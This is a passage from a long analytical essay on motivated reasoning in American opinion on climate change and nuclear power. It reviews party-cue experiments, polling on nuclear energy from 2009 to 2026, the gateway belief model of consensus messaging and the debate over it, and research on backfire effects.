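But failing to find a word is hard to interpret. The letters may look as though they could form one, and a sensible person can be unsure how far to lower their confidence. If they lower it only to 44% on average, their average confidence over many puzzles rises to 58%. Looking for flaws in an argument is similar, because a flaw is obvious once found, but failing to find one proves little. If two people each search the other side's arguments for flaws, their beliefs will diverge, and Dorst argues that each of them can still expect every search to make their beliefs more accurate. A stricter Bayesian would reply that a person who knows they find half the words should lower their confidence below 44%.

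Levy (2021), in *Bad Beliefs*, puts more weight on whom people trust than on how they examine arguments. People learn almost everything they know about the atmosphere or the inside of a reactor from others, so it makes sense to defer to those who seem competent and well disposed. A climate sceptic who listens to a doubter with impressive credentials is responding reasonably to misleading signs of trustworthiness. Levy mainly blames those who spread these signs, and proposes improving the information people receive instead of correcting how they reason.

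Levy's account can explain a wide gap in beliefs without assuming any motive. It can't easily explain Thaler's result, because True News and Fake News were picked at random and had no reputation to judge them by. It is also harder to apply to nuclear power, because sources that mislead people about nuclear power may be right about the climate, and vice versa. Environmental organisations that exaggerate the danger of reactors have often described the climate accurately, so a liberal who has found them reliable about carbon dioxide has an honest reason to believe them about nuclear waste.

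## Party positions and the rise in support for nuclear power

Voters look to their party, as well as to environmental organisations, on questions they can't investigate themselves. A party cue is information that a party or its leaders support or oppose a policy, and following one can be a sensible shortcut. Suppose Frank, a Republican, hears about an energy bill he has no time to read. In his experience, Republicans in Congress support 80% of the bills he would like if he studied them and 30% of the bills he would dislike. If he initially sees a 50% chance that he would like this bill, learning that they support it raises the chance to 73%, and learning that they oppose it lowers the chance to 22%.

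Frank's opinion depends heavily on his party's position, though he isn't trying to please the party. He uses its position as a shortcut, which works only if the party's leaders share his values. The party's position should matter much less to him once he knows what the bill says, whereas a voter moved by loyalty might follow the party even after reading every clause.

People can also take a cue from the other party's position. *Psychological Barriers to Bipartisan Public Support for Climate Policy* (Van Boven, Ehret and Sherman, 2018) quotes Bob Inglis, a former Republican congressman from South Carolina, who admitted dismissing climate change for six years without looking into the science: "All I knew was that Al Gore was for it." He later changed his mind, proposed a carbon tax and lost his party's primary in 2010.

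### The same policy from either party

In a 2003 experiment by the psychologist Geoffrey Cohen, liberal and conservative students read about either a generous or a stringent welfare policy. Some were told that 95% of House Democrats and 10% of House Republicans supported it, and others were told the reverse. Liberals favoured whichever policy the Democrats supported, even the stringent one, and conservatives followed the Republicans in the same way. The students knew what the policies contained, so they seem to have followed their party more out of loyalty than as a shortcut for judging the policy.

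Van Boven and colleagues tried the same thing in their survey about carbon taxes and cap-and-trade. They surveyed a national panel of 458 Democrats, 433 Republicans and 165 independents in the autumn of 2014. Prominent Democrats had championed cap-and-trade, while some conservatives favoured the tax. The researchers told some participants that House Democrats had proposed the policy and Republicans opposed it, and told the rest the opposite. Participants then rated their support for the policy from −3 to 3.

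| Average support | Democrats propose it | Republicans propose it | Effect of own party proposing it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Democrats | 1.45 | 0.85 | +0.60 |
| Republicans | −0.07 | 0.67 | +0.74 |
| **Gap between the parties** | **1.52** | **0.18** | |

The same people's answers about belief in climate change had a standard deviation of 1.1 among Democrats and 1.6 among Republicans. If their support for the policies varied about as much, each effect is roughly half a standard deviation, more than twice the effect of the geoengineering story on either cultural group. People were also more likely to agree to email their representative in support of the policy when their own party had proposed it. Among Democrats, 43% agreed when their own party had proposed it and 30% when Republicans had. Among Republicans, 30% agreed when their own party had proposed it and 22% when Democrats had.

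Averaged over the two versions, Democrats supported carbon pricing 0.85 points more than Republicans did. The sponsor's party shifted that gap by 0.67 points, narrowing it to 0.18 when Republicans proposed the policy and widening it to 1.52 when Democrats did. Because the narrow gap can be explained by the sponsor's effect nearly offsetting the existing difference, it does not necessarily mean that a Republican carbon policy would hardly divide Americans. The researchers are also cautious about the gap, partly because Democrats held the presidency but not the House at the time.

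The sponsor mattered about twice as much as the choice of policy. Participants preferred the carbon tax to cap-and-trade by 0.33 points, and this preference was about equally strong in both parties. However, both policies put a price on carbon, so the experiment was unlikely to find a large effect of policy content.

When the researchers asked participants what should influence a good citizen's opinion of a policy, 86% gave more weight to the policy's content than to the parties' positions, and 5% gave more weight to the parties' positions. If participants were using their party's position as a shortcut, most either disapproved of doing so or did not notice they were doing it.

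The experiment always paired support from one party with opposition from the other, so it can't show whether people were attracted by their own side's proposal or put off by the other side's. It also had no version in which both parties were in favour, as they have been with nuclear power for several years.

### Overestimating the other side's opposition

Participants also guessed how the average Democrat and Republican would rate the policy they had read about. They were nearly right about how much partisans supported their own party's proposals, but badly underestimated support for the other party's. They put Republican support for a Democratic proposal at −0.82, when it was close to neutral, and Democratic support for a Republican proposal at −0.05, when it was 0.85. They therefore thought changing the sponsor moved Republicans by 1.75 points and Democrats by 1.60, more than double the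 real effects.

In a second survey, of 1,065 people in 2016, participants underestimated how much Republicans believe in climate change. They guessed 0.15 on the same scale, when the true average was 0.67. Republican participants also guessed too low, at 0.41.

Van Boven and colleagues think these mistakes sustain themselves. A Republican who expects other Republicans to reject a Democratic policy has a reason to reject it too, or at least to keep quiet. In the researchers' statistical analysis, the party sponsoring a policy affected people's support largely through their guesses about what fellow party members thought of it. But people often assume that others feel as they do, so their own opinions of the policy may have shaped those guesses.

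People also misjudge how much others resist evidence. In *Divergence between predicted and actual perception of climate information*, Tohidi, Balietti and colleagues (2025) asked 795 people to predict how news articles about climate change would affect sceptics. Those who favoured climate action expected no effect, and sceptics expected other sceptics to become more sceptical. The researchers then gave 1,000 American sceptics either one of 60 such articles or an article on an unrelated subject. Both groups' predictions were wrong, as the climate articles raised sceptics' concern by more than 0.2 standard deviations. Support for climate policy, however, rose only among the weaker sceptics.

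### How the Green New Deal became partisan

The Green New Deal, a plan promoted by progressive Democrats, was almost unknown at the end of 2018. Researchers at Yale and George Mason universities described it to registered voters as a way to get all of the country's electricity from clean, renewable sources within ten years, improve infrastructure and train people for new jobs. Reynolds reports in *Poll* that the researchers deliberately left out which politicians supported it. 92% of Democrats and 64% of Republicans supported the plan.

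Republican politicians and conservative commentators then attacked the plan for months. According to Axios' *The state of the Green New Deal* (2019), the share of voters who had heard of it rose from 17% in December to 58% in April. Democratic support hardly changed, but Republican support fell sharply, as figures in Pacific Standard's *Did Fox News Quash Republican Support for the Green New Deal?* (2019) show:

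| Support for the Green New Deal | December 2018 | April 2019 |
|---|---|---|
| Moderate Republicans | 75% | 64% |
| Conservative Republicans | 57% | 32% |
| Republicans who watch Fox News more than once a week | 54% | 22% |
| Other Republicans | 71% | 56% |

In *The development of partisan polarization over the Green New Deal*, Gustafson, Rosenthal and colleagues (2019) found that Republicans who had heard the most about the plan were the least likely to support it. Republicans who watched Fox News, a conservative channel, were more likely both to know of the plan and to oppose it. This held after the researchers adjusted for other explanations, though regular viewers may still have differed from other Republicans in ways the surveys did not measure, such as how closely they followed politics.

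Party cues may not explain all of the rapid fall in support for the Green New Deal. The first survey's description listed benefits and no costs. In February 2019, Democrats introduced a resolution in Congress that added guaranteed jobs and health care, which many Republicans would dislike whoever proposed them. Voters were learning what the plan contained while learning who was behind it. It may now be impossible to ask about its contents without suggesting who backs it. McConnell, who studied support for such plans among rural residents, notes that the phrase "Green New Deal" may itself have become a party cue.

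### Support for nuclear power, question by question

Recent presidents of both parties have favoured nuclear power, and support has risen among voters of both. The size of the rise depends on the survey question. Gallup asks whether people favour using nuclear energy to provide electricity, most recently in *Americans Divided on Nuclear Energy* (2022), *Americans' Support for Nuclear Energy Highest in a Decade* (2023) and *Nuclear Energy Support Near Record High in U.S*, which covers 2025. Pew Research Center asks whether to build more plants in *Support for expanding nuclear power is up in both parties since 2020* (2025), and whether the federal government should encourage nuclear power in *Americans’ Shifting Views on Energy Issues* (2026).

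| Question | Earlier survey | Later survey | Gap between the parties |
|---|---|---|---|
| Favour using nuclear energy (Gallup) | 2022: Republicans 60%, Democrats 39% | 2025: Republicans 74%, Democrats 46% | 21 points, then 28 |
| Favour more nuclear plants (Pew Research Center) | 2020: Republicans 53%, Democrats 37% | 2025: Republicans 69%, Democrats 52% | 16 points, then 17 |
| Government should encourage it (Pew Research Center) | 2022: Republicans 42%, Democrats 32% | 2026: Republicans 54%, Democrats 38% | 10 points, then 16 |

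Support rose in both parties on all three questions, but the parties did not move closer together. The gap between them stayed about the same on one question and widened on the other two. Gallup's samples are small enough that the change in its gap could be due to chance.

Much of the rise on Gallup's question is also a recovery of earlier support. In 2009, 76% of Republicans and 54% of Democrats favoured nuclear energy, both slightly higher than in 2025. The experiment with the invented nuclear engineer also took place in 2009. Since Democrats were almost evenly split then, it is less surprising that the engineer's position on nuclear waste divided people less than the climate scientist's position on warming did.

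In March 2026, 46% of Americans told Gallup that the country should put more emphasis on nuclear power, the most since the question began in 2013 (*Less Support in U.S. for Solar, Wind Energy; More for Nuclear*, 2026). Support was 52% among Republicans and 42% among Democrats, the smallest party gap for any of the six energy sources Gallup asked about. Nuclear power looks like common ground partly because Republicans have turned against the alternatives. Only 22% of Republicans wanted more emphasis on wind, compared with 81% of Democrats. In Pew's surveys, the share of Republicans who would prioritize renewable energy over fossil fuels fell from 65% in 2020 to 28% in 2026.

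The gap between the parties disappears in ecoAmerica's *Americans See Nuclear, Wind, and Solar as Key to Affordable Power* (2026), a November survey by a group that campaigns for climate action. In both parties, 84% said it was important to use nuclear energy together with wind and solar to help provide affordable electricity. Respondents could agree with that because they like solar power or want lower bills. But when Gallup asked in March about a nuclear plant in the respondent's own area, 59% of Republicans were in favour and 59% of Democrats were opposed.

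### Why support rose

Gallup's preferred explanation is energy prices. Since 1994, Americans have generally supported nuclear energy more when oil was expensive. Most favoured it between 2004 and 2015, and 54% opposed it in 2016, when petrol was cheap. This pattern spans two decades, which makes it better evidence than a single coincidence in timing, but it has not held recently. The share of Americans who worry a great deal about the cost and availability of energy fell from 47% in 2022 to 35% in 2025, while support for nuclear energy rose by ten points. Democrats and Republicans were also about equally worried in 2025, yet only Republicans had become more supportive since 2023. Prices may still have contributed to the latest figures, because Pew's 2026 survey took place a few weeks into a conflict with Iran that had raised petrol prices.

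Some direct evidence suggests that concern about the climate has increased support for nuclear power. When Pew asked supporters of new plants for their main reason in 2025, 40% said that nuclear power is clean or low in carbon, while 13% mentioned economic benefits and 10% reliability. But people can think of a respectable reason after they have made up their minds. In Gallup's 2022 survey, 34% of those who worried a great deal about climate change favoured nuclear energy, compared with 70% of those who worried little or not at all. Climate concern may have persuaded some Democrats, but it can hardly explain why Republicans, who worry less, also became more supportive.

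Agreement between party leaders may explain the rise, and experiments on other policies support this explanation. If voters follow their own party's leaders, support should rise in each party when its leaders promote nuclear power. The timing fits fairly well for Democrats. President Biden made nuclear power part of his climate plan and offered billions of dollars to keep plants open. Democratic support on Gallup's question rose from 39% in 2022 to 46% in 2023 and then stopped rising. Pew Research Center (2023) had already found that half of Democrats favoured more plants, only two points below the 2025 figure.

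The timing is less convincing for Republicans, whose leaders had supported nuclear power for years and so gave voters little new to follow. Donald Trump's return to office may not explain the 12-point rise in Republican support on Gallup's question between 2023 and March 2025. He signed his four executive orders on nuclear power in May 2025, after Gallup and Pew had both finished interviewing. In Pew's surveys, 14 points of the 16-point rise in overall support for more plants had occurred by 2023.

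Leaders may also be following voters. The Washington Examiner's *Support for nuclear power surges amid electricity price hikes* (2025) describes Kathy Hochul, New York's Democratic governor, discussing new plants with Trump. Tomich's *Democratic governors turn to nuclear power as response to energy crunch* (2026) reports that officials in Democratic states are embracing nuclear energy as demand for electricity surges and federal money for renewables runs out. Both reports came well after most of the rise in support among Democrats.

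Timing also makes it hard to attribute the rise in support to data centres for artificial intelligence, because their demand for electricity became a prominent public issue only after most of the rise in Pew's surveys had happened. That demand may be helping to keep support high, since 70% of people in the ecoAmerica survey wanted data centres to use clean energy, with nuclear power given as an example. However, PBS News' *The one issue where Republicans and Democrats are unified before the midterms* (2026) reports growing concern about the environmental effects of artificial intelligence, and people who share this concern may prefer fewer data centres to more reactors.

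Fading memories of accidents do not explain the rise in support well, because memories fade gradually and support did not rise gradually after Fukushima. On Gallup's question about emphasis, support fell from 37% in 2013 to 32% in 2019, then jumped to 39% in 2021. Pew's figures for 2016, which Exchange Monitor's *Morning Briefing* (2025) gives as 51% of Republicans and 38% of Democrats, were almost the same as those for 2020.

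In Pew's 2025 survey, 75% of Republicans aged 65 and over wanted more nuclear plants, compared with 61% of those under 30, even though the older group is old enough to remember Three Mile Island and Chernobyl. Older people were less willing than younger ones to have a plant nearby, so memories of the accidents may matter more when the risk is local. The ecoAmerica survey finds that worries about safety and waste have generally eased since 2018, but people might worry less because they have come to support nuclear power for some other reason.

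### The Greens in Finland and Germany

Green parties are a harder test than the Democrats, because opposition to nuclear power helped bring many of their members together. Finland's Greens left the government in 2002, and again in 2014, over decisions to allow new reactors. In May 2022 they voted to recognise nuclear power as a sustainable source of energy, after years of campaigning by some members.

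Germany's Greens, who grew partly out of the antinuclear movement, continued to oppose nuclear power. They were in government in 2022 when Russia cut off most of the country's gas, and agreed only to keep the last three reactors running until April 2023 instead of closing them at the end of 2022. Polls at the time found that most Germans thought the closures were a mistake, while most Green voters approved of them.

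Both parties wanted to cut carbon emissions, and both countries lost Russian energy supplies that year, so neither climate concern nor an energy shortage is enough by itself to change a party's position. But the parties faced different choices, because Finland was starting up a new reactor and had almost finished a repository for its nuclear waste, while Germany had spent two decades winding down its nuclear industry.

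Parties on the right can also change their positions. Germany's Christian Democrats extended the lives of the country's reactors in 2010, reversed that decision within months because of the Fukushima accident, and were criticising the reactor closures by 2023.

### Nuclear power as a mark of identity

Opposition to nuclear power does not seem to be a strong mark of being a Democrat. If it were, most Democrats would probably hold that view firmly and give it up slowly. But support for more plants rose by 13 points among Democrats in about three years, with no sign of a revolt against the leaders who encouraged it. Bisconti Research (2026), a polling firm that specialises in nuclear energy, finds that most Americans are "fence-sitters" who only somewhat favour or somewhat oppose it. Gallup's 2025 figures support this, with 52% of people giving one of those two answers. However, Gallup found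 about two strong supporters for every strong opponent, while Bisconti found six.

Opinion on nuclear power also differs more by sex than by party. In the detailed results from Gallup (2026), 61% of men and 31% of women wanted more emphasis on nuclear power, a gap three times as wide as the one between the parties. Pew found a 30-point gap between men and women on building more plants, with men more favourable in both parties. Party loyalty cannot explain a gap that appears within each party, but the gap may be related to the values that Kahan and his colleagues linked to white men's lower concern about risk.

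A defender of identity-protective cognition could reply that party leaders decide what loyalty requires, so Democrats were free to change their minds once Biden had shown that a good Democrat could favour nuclear power. This is plausible, but the theory would then explain stable and changing opinions equally well. It would help to know how strongly Democrats associated opposition to nuclear power with their party before 2021.

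Polls about policy are also a limited test of a theory about beliefs. An egalitarian communitarian who still thinks reactors are dangerous might accept them to cut emissions, and would then count as a new supporter.

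## Telling people what scientists agree on

People can take cues from scientists as well as from politicians, but only if they know what the scientists think. *The Scientific Consensus on Climate Change as a Gateway Belief* (van der Linden, Leiserowitz and colleagues, 2015) reports that in 2014 only 12% of Americans put agreement among climate scientists at 90% or higher. Consensus messages are meant to correct this underestimate by stating, usually in one sentence, that 97% of climate scientists have concluded that human-caused climate change is happening.

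A sentence stating how many scientists agree could correct people who have never heard the figure. But if people discount scientists whose conclusions their group dislikes, as the 2009 experiment suggested, they might discount the 97% who agree as well. Most researchers now accept that such a sentence changes what people believe scientists think, though they disagree about whether it changes anything else.

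### The gateway belief model

Van der Linden and his colleagues proposed that a consensus message works through a chain of changes:

1. The reader sees the percentage and raises their own estimate of how many climate scientists agree.
2. The higher estimate makes the reader more convinced that the climate is changing and that people are the cause, and more worried about it.
3. These beliefs, and the worry, make the reader more willing to support action.

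They called this the gateway belief model, because the estimate of agreement opens the way to the other changes.

In one experiment, 1,104 Americans answered the same questions on scales from 0 to 100 at the start and end of a survey. In between, ten groups saw versions of the message that 97% of climate scientists have concluded that human-caused climate change is happening, in forms such as a plain sentence, a pie chart or a metaphor. A control group read entertainment news instead. The message raised people's estimates of scientific agreement by 12.8 points compared with the control group.

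The researchers then fitted a statistical model to the changes in people's answers. When someone's estimate of scientific agreement rose by 10 points, their belief that the climate is changing tended to rise by 1.2 points, and their belief that human activity is responsible by 1.5 points. A 10-point rise in worry was associated with a 1.9-point rise in support for action.

Multiplying the numbers along every route from the estimate to support gives about 0.04 points of support for each point of estimated agreement. The message should therefore add about half a point out of 100 to support for action through its effect on the estimate. This effect is very small even if every link in the chain is real.

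### Kahan's reanalysis

The 2015 paper reported that average support for action rose from 75.2 to 76.9. Kahan (2017), in *The “Gateway Belief” illusion*, pointed out that these averages combined people who had seen the message with a control group who had read about Star Wars. When he separated them, support had risen only 2.1 points more in the message groups than in the control group, and belief that the climate is changing only 2.5 points more. Neither difference was statistically significant. The message had statistically significant effects on worry and on the question about human causes, but it explained less than 1% of the variation in how those answers changed.

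The question about human causes asked people to assume that climate change is happening and then say how much of it is due to human activity. Someone who thinks the planet is not warming could give a higher answer without coming to believe that it is.

Kahan also objected to the statistical model. The researchers randomly assigned who saw the message, but they could not assign how much each person's estimate changed. The links from the estimate to beliefs, worry and support therefore rest on correlations, which the experiment was meant to improve on. People who wanted to please the researchers, or who became more interested in the climate during the survey, might have raised all their answers together.

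Van der Linden, Leiserowitz and Maibach replied in *Gateway illusion or cultural cognition confusion?* that a message can affect support indirectly even when its overall effect is too small to detect. They also noted that the comparison was imprecise because the control group had only 115 people, while 989 saw a message. Both points are right. The 2.1-point difference in support has a margin of error of about 2.6 points, so the experiment could not distinguish a half-point effect from no effect or from a four-point effect.

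They added that they had first included direct links from the message to beliefs, worry and support, but dropped them because the links made no difference once the model included the estimate of agreement. This doesn't fully answer Kahan's objection. The data are consistent with the chain, but an experiment that changes only the message cannot prove that the estimate changes the beliefs.

### A sample six times as large

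The argument about statistical significance mattered less after a larger experiment, which van der Linden, Leiserowitz and Maibach (2019) report in full in *The gateway belief model*. They recruited 6,301 Americans, matched to the population on characteristics such as age, education and political ideology, and gave about half of them the 97% message and the rest a word-sorting task. The last column of the table gives the effect of the message in standard deviations.

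| Outcome | Change with message | Change without | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Estimate of agreement (0–100) | +16.8 | +0.6 | 0.88 |
| Belief that the planet is warming (1–7) | +0.21 | +0.08 | 0.14 |
| Belief that people are the cause (1–7) | +0.27 | +0.07 | 0.23 |
| Worry (1–7) | +0.28 | +0.18 | 0.11 |
| Support for action (1–7) | +0.11 | +0.03 | 0.09 |

All five effects were statistically significant. The control group's worry also rose, by 0.18 points, nearly two thirds as much as in the message group, although its members had only sorted words and answered questions. This supports Kahan's complaint about averages that combine the groups, because some of the change in such a survey has nothing to do with the message.

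The new effects are about the size Kahan had calculated from the old data. On a 100-point scale, the message added roughly 2.2 points to belief in warming and 1.3 to support for action, compared with his 2.5 and 2.1. The two sides therefore disagree more about how to describe the effects than about their size. Kahan objected to using a huge sample to make a trivial effect statistically significant. But a larger sample does not create an effect, and using one was the obvious way to find out whether this effect was zero.

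An effect of 0.09 standard deviations would move a person from the middle of a group past fewer than 4% of its members. In the carbon pricing experiment, telling people that their own party had proposed the policy had about five times as large an effect on support, though they were asked about a particular policy rather than about "doing more". Van der Linden and his colleagues reply that the message is a single sentence and cheap to repeat to millions of people. They also quote Kahan's 2003 defence of cultural worldviews against a critic who complained that these worldviews explained only 1.6% of the variation in attitudes to gun control.

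### Results from other experiments and countries

*Scientific-Consensus Communication About Contested Science* (van Stekelenburg, Schaap and colleagues, 2022) combined 43 experiments on climate change, genetically modified food and vaccination. A single message about the scientific consensus raised people's estimates of scientific agreement by 0.55 standard deviations and their belief in the scientific claim itself by 0.12.

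Most of those experiments took place in the United States. For *A 27-country test of communicating the scientific consensus on climate change*, Većkalov, Geiger and colleagues (2024) surveyed 10,527 people on six continents. One group read the usual statement of the 97% scientific consensus, and the control group read that 97% of dentists recommend brushing your teeth twice a day. People who have just seen a high number may give a high number when asked for one, so showing both groups the same number was a useful control.

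The climate message raised estimates of scientific agreement by 0.47 standard deviations. It raised belief that the climate is changing by 0.06, belief that people are the cause by 0.10, and worry by 0.05. The estimated effect on support for public action was 0.02, and the evidence slightly favored no effect.

These effects are at most about half the size of those in the American replication, perhaps because participants' estimates needed less correction. The average participant already put agreement at about 85%, and the message had less effect on the estimates of people who had heard the figure before. Većkalov and her colleagues recruited mainly through social media and mailing lists, and 68% of participants had a university degree. People who know less about the climate might respond more, but the study cannot show by how much.

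A third group also read that 88% of climate scientists agree that climate change is a crisis. This had no further effect on worry, support for action or even belief that climate change is a crisis. Participants had guessed about 84% beforehand, so they learned little from the figure.

Većkalov and her colleagues could not test the whole gateway model, because they asked about beliefs, worry and support only after the message. Other studies have tested more of it, with mixed results. *The Gateway Belief Model* (2025), a preregistered replication in China, concludes that consensus messages can increase support for action, especially among people who feel less affected by global warming. Logemann, Rode and colleagues (2025), in *The gateway (mis)belief model*, studied the reverse process in two American datasets of 207 and 755 people. Climate misinformation lowered people's estimates of scientific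 agreement, and lower estimates were associated with less support for action.

Telling people that scientists agree on vaccines seems to raise their estimates of that agreement without increasing their support for vaccination. *Strong correlational but no causal evidence* describes studies in which a message raised these estimates by about 10 points. People who perceived more agreement were also more supportive of vaccination, but the studies found no evidence that perceiving more agreement caused the greater support.

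A message can also irritate people who feel that someone is telling them what to think, a response psychologists call reactance. Rode (2022) notes that one team found a negative indirect effect on policy support through reactance, but that the message's total effect on support was unknown. The gateway model has the same problem with its positive indirect effect, which runs through people's estimate of scientific agreement. Both effects could be real, and only a comparison with people who saw no message shows which is larger. In the 2019 and 2024 experiments, the results of that comparison were slightly positive and close to zero.

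It is less clear how long these effects last. Većkalov and her colleagues cite research in which people's estimates of scientific agreement were still higher days or weeks later. Kahan cites an experiment by Deryugina and Shurchkov in which a consensus message immediately strengthened belief in human-caused climate change but did not raise support for climate policies. The change in belief had disappeared six months later.

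### Conservatives and the 97% figure

In the American experiments, consensus messages raised conservatives' estimates of scientific agreement more than liberals', although conservatives should resist such messages if identity governs how people receive them. Conservatives in the 2019 study began at 62% and liberals at 76%, so conservatives had further to go. Conservatives' own beliefs, worry and support for action did not reliably change more or less than liberals' did. The two sides therefore moved closer on what scientists think, but the gap in their own opinions stayed about as wide as before. The meta-analyses that Većkalov and her colleagues reviewed found no difference by ideology.

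In the 27 countries, the message also corrected estimates more among people with little trust in climate scientists, and slightly more among right-leaning people, though the evidence for the difference by politics was weak. This was again partly because these groups' first estimates were lower. Among people who had first guessed 75%, those on the left were likely to raise their estimates more than those on the right. That could reflect some resistance to the message on the right, but right-leaning people may also have been surer of their first guess.

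These comparisons by ideology and trust covered only estimates of scientific agreement, and Kahan's test of climate knowledge suggested that people can know what scientists think without sharing their view. Van der Linden and his colleagues similarly suggest that changing one's idea of what scientists think threatens a person's identity less than changing one's own view. This would explain why telling conservatives about the agreement strongly affects their estimates of it, and it is also a reason to expect those estimates to have only a weak effect on their own views.

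The results count against the prediction that consensus messages drive the two sides apart. The main evidence for that prediction was Cook and Lewandowsky's experiment, in which Americans who strongly supported free markets moved away from the scientists' view. According to van der Linden and colleagues, Cook, Lewandowsky and Ecker tested this again with a larger American sample and did not find the same reaction.

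However, these results don't refute the idea of biased counting. People in the 2009 experiment judged one scientist at a time and could dismiss each one they disagreed with. A consensus message gives people the total, so there is no individual scientist to dismiss. They may go back to their own count the next time they see a scientist on television.

### A message about nuclear power

Researchers have rarely tested consensus messages on nuclear power, where they would be unwelcome to the left. Van der Linden and colleagues cite work by Kobayashi as evidence that such messages can also change how much people think scientists agree about nuclear power. The most direct American test is Bullock and Courtel's *Using consensus messaging and social identity to influence perceptions about nuclear power* (2026), an experiment with 901 Democrats and 733 Republicans recruited from an online marketplace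 for small paid tasks.

Participants guessed what percentage of one group (scientists, their own party or the other party) supports expanding nuclear energy. They then saw the actual figure for at least five seconds and guessed again. The figure for scientists was 65%. Afterwards they rated nuclear energy on six scales, such as unsafe to safe and expensive to inexpensive, and answered questions about their interest and trust in science. Some participants saw the word "atomic" instead of "nuclear", which made no difference to their view of the technology.

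Estimates rose by 6.7 points on average. People who learned about scientists raised theirs by 9 points more than the others did, which implies a rise of about 12 points in that group and an average of about 3 points across the other two groups.

The scientist message raised people's estimates less the more conservative they were, by about 1.2 points for each step on a seven-point scale from very liberal to very conservative. Bullock and Courtel had predicted this because conservatives tend to trust scientists less. But conservatives in the climate experiments also tended to trust scientists less, and they raised their estimates more than liberals did. Support for nuclear power is also the usual Republican position, so conservatives had good reason to welcome this figure. Perhaps conservatives began with higher guesses and so had less to correct. The analysis did not account for people's first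 guesses, so it cannot show whether this explanation is right.

Attitudes did not change as the gateway model predicts. Bullock and Courtel report that people whose estimates rose more had more positive attitudes to nuclear energy. They also report that, in another analysis, the rise in estimates after the scientist message led to less positive attitudes and less trust in science. These findings are hard to reconcile. The first comes from a test of whether attitudes differed between people whose estimates changed differently. That test alone does not show the direction of the difference.

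### What the design can show

Every participant saw a message about support for nuclear energy, so there was no control group. Participants also rated nuclear energy only once, at the end. The experiment would therefore have shown no effect if the scientist and party messages had all improved attitudes equally, or all worsened them equally.

Bullock and Courtel say the own-party message resembled a backfire effect, because it had a negative effect of 6.8 points on people's estimates. That number is a difference between groups, not a fall in their estimates. They seem to have compared people who learned about their own party with people who learned about the other one. If so, the overall average implies that people's estimates of the other party's support rose by about 7 points, while their estimates of their own party's support hardly changed.

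This could easily be correct learning. In a 2022 Gallup poll quoted in the paper, 39% of Democrats and 60% of Republicans favoured nuclear energy. If participants saw figures like these, a Democrat who had guessed that half of Democrats were in favour should have lowered that guess to 39%, and a Republican who had guessed the same for Republicans should have raised it to 60%. In a combined average, the two corrections would largely cancel out. Van Boven and his colleagues also found that people tend to underestimate the other party's support for climate policies. If they do the same with nuclear energy, accurate learning would raise their estimates of support more for the other party than for their own. Comparing separate results for Democrats and Republicans with the true figures would show whether anyone's estimates had become less accurate.

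The uneven group sizes raise another doubt. The scientist group had 687 people, the own-party group 547 and the other-party group 400. Random assignment with equal odds would almost never produce groups this uneven. The researchers may have deliberately assigned more people to one message, which would be harmless. But if more people dropped out after some messages than after others, the remaining groups may have differed from each other in ways that affected the results.

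### Agreement on a fact and support for a policy

Even a flawless version of this experiment would not be closely comparable to the climate ones, because the 65% and the 97% measure agreement with different kinds of claim. Whether people are warming the planet is a factual question, and climate scientists have studied evidence that most readers never will, so their agreement that people are warming it is a good reason to believe it.

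Whether to build more nuclear plants is partly a question of values, and scientists have no special authority on values. A reader could accept the 65% figure, trust the scientists behind it, and still reasonably oppose new plants. That reader's unchanged attitude would not be a sign of motivated reasoning.

The two percentages also come from different groups of scientists. The 97% refers to climate scientists, while the 65% comes from a Pew Research Center survey, published in 2015, of members of the American Association for the Advancement of Science, a general society open to people in every field. A biologist or astronomer in the society may be well informed about reactors, but probably no better informed than many engineers outside it. The 65% figure was also about a decade old, and scientists, like the public, may have become more favourable to nuclear energy since.

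A 65% majority is also a weak consensus. About a third of scientists did not favour more nuclear plants, and readers who had guessed 80% would learn that scientists are more divided than they had thought. Većkalov and her colleagues wondered whether even 88% was too low to persuade people that climate change is a crisis.

A closer match would be to tell people what share of specialists in energy and public health agree that nuclear power causes fewer deaths than coal per unit of electricity. This is a factual question, and many egalitarian communitarians would not welcome the reassuring answer. The researchers would need to measure beliefs before and after the message and include a group that saw an unrelated message, like the sentence about dentists. The message would still cover only part of the dispute, because experts disagree about costs and severe accidents.

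## Other attempts to persuade people who disagree

Most attempts at persuasion offer an argument, a fact or a story instead of citing how many experts agree. Some campaigners avoid their opponents because they fear a backfire effect, in which a message moves its audience away from the view it was meant to support. Identity-protective cognition is a reason to expect this effect, because someone who feels their group is under attack may look harder for counter-arguments and become more certain.

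### The fear of making things worse

Hart and Nisbet (2012), in *Boomerang Effects in Science Communication*, reported such an effect on climate policy. They recruited 240 adults in shopping malls in rural upstate New York. A third of them read nothing, and the rest read a news story warning that climate change could spread diseases such as West Nile virus among people who work outdoors. The story named and pictured eight farmers, who were from upstate New York, Georgia or France depending on the version. Everyone then answered questions about government action, including more regulation and higher taxes for polluting businesses.

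On average, the stories did not change support for government action. But Democrats who read one supported it more than Democrats in the control group, and Republicans supported it less, at least when the farmers lived far away. Republicans also identified less with distant farmers than with local ones, whereas Democrats identified with both about equally.

This is thin evidence for a backfire effect. Participants rated themselves from 0 (strong Democrat) to 6 (strong Republican), and the average was 2.6. If their answers roughly followed a bell curve, about a third leaned Republican, or some 25 people in each group. The analysis's figure for "strongly partisan Republicans" is for someone at 4.5 on the scale, between leaning Republican and being an ordinary Republican. Letting the effect of the stories vary with party raised the share of variation explained from 29% to 31%. The experiment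 measured support for policies, not belief in the health risk, so a Republican may have accepted the warning and still disliked the taxes.

Much of the wider fear that corrections backfire goes back to a 2010 experiment by Nyhan and Reifler. Conservatives who read that Iraq had no weapons of mass destruction became more convinced that such weapons had been found. *The Elusive Backfire Effect* (Wood and Porter, 2016) reports five experiments that looked for the same reaction on 52 issues, with more than 10,100 people. The experiments included polarised issues because backfire seemed most likely there, but no correction backfired.

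Researchers interviewed by Poynter (2016) said that people are especially happy to accept a correction that contradicts the other side. Unwelcome corrections still moved people at least part of the way towards the facts. Motivated reasoning can therefore weaken the effect of a message without reversing it.

Wood and Porter studied beliefs about facts, so their result does not directly contradict a backfire effect on policy views. Tohidi and colleagues' experiment, which gave climate articles to American sceptics, comes closer to doing so. Both sceptics and climate advocates had expected 35 of the 60 articles to backfire, but even those 35 strengthened sceptics' belief that climate change is serious. Across all the articles, average support for policies, plans to change behaviour and donations to campaign groups stayed about the same.

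Some earlier backfires may have come from poor measurement. *Correcting vaccine misinformation* repeated an experiment in which correcting vaccine myths had seemed to strengthen belief in them. It used several questions per outcome instead of one, since single questions are often unreliable, and the backfire did not reappear. Participants may also guess what a researcher hopes to find and answer accordingly. A clumsy message could still anger people, but campaigners have much more reason to expect a small effect than a backfire.

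### Messengers from the audience's own side

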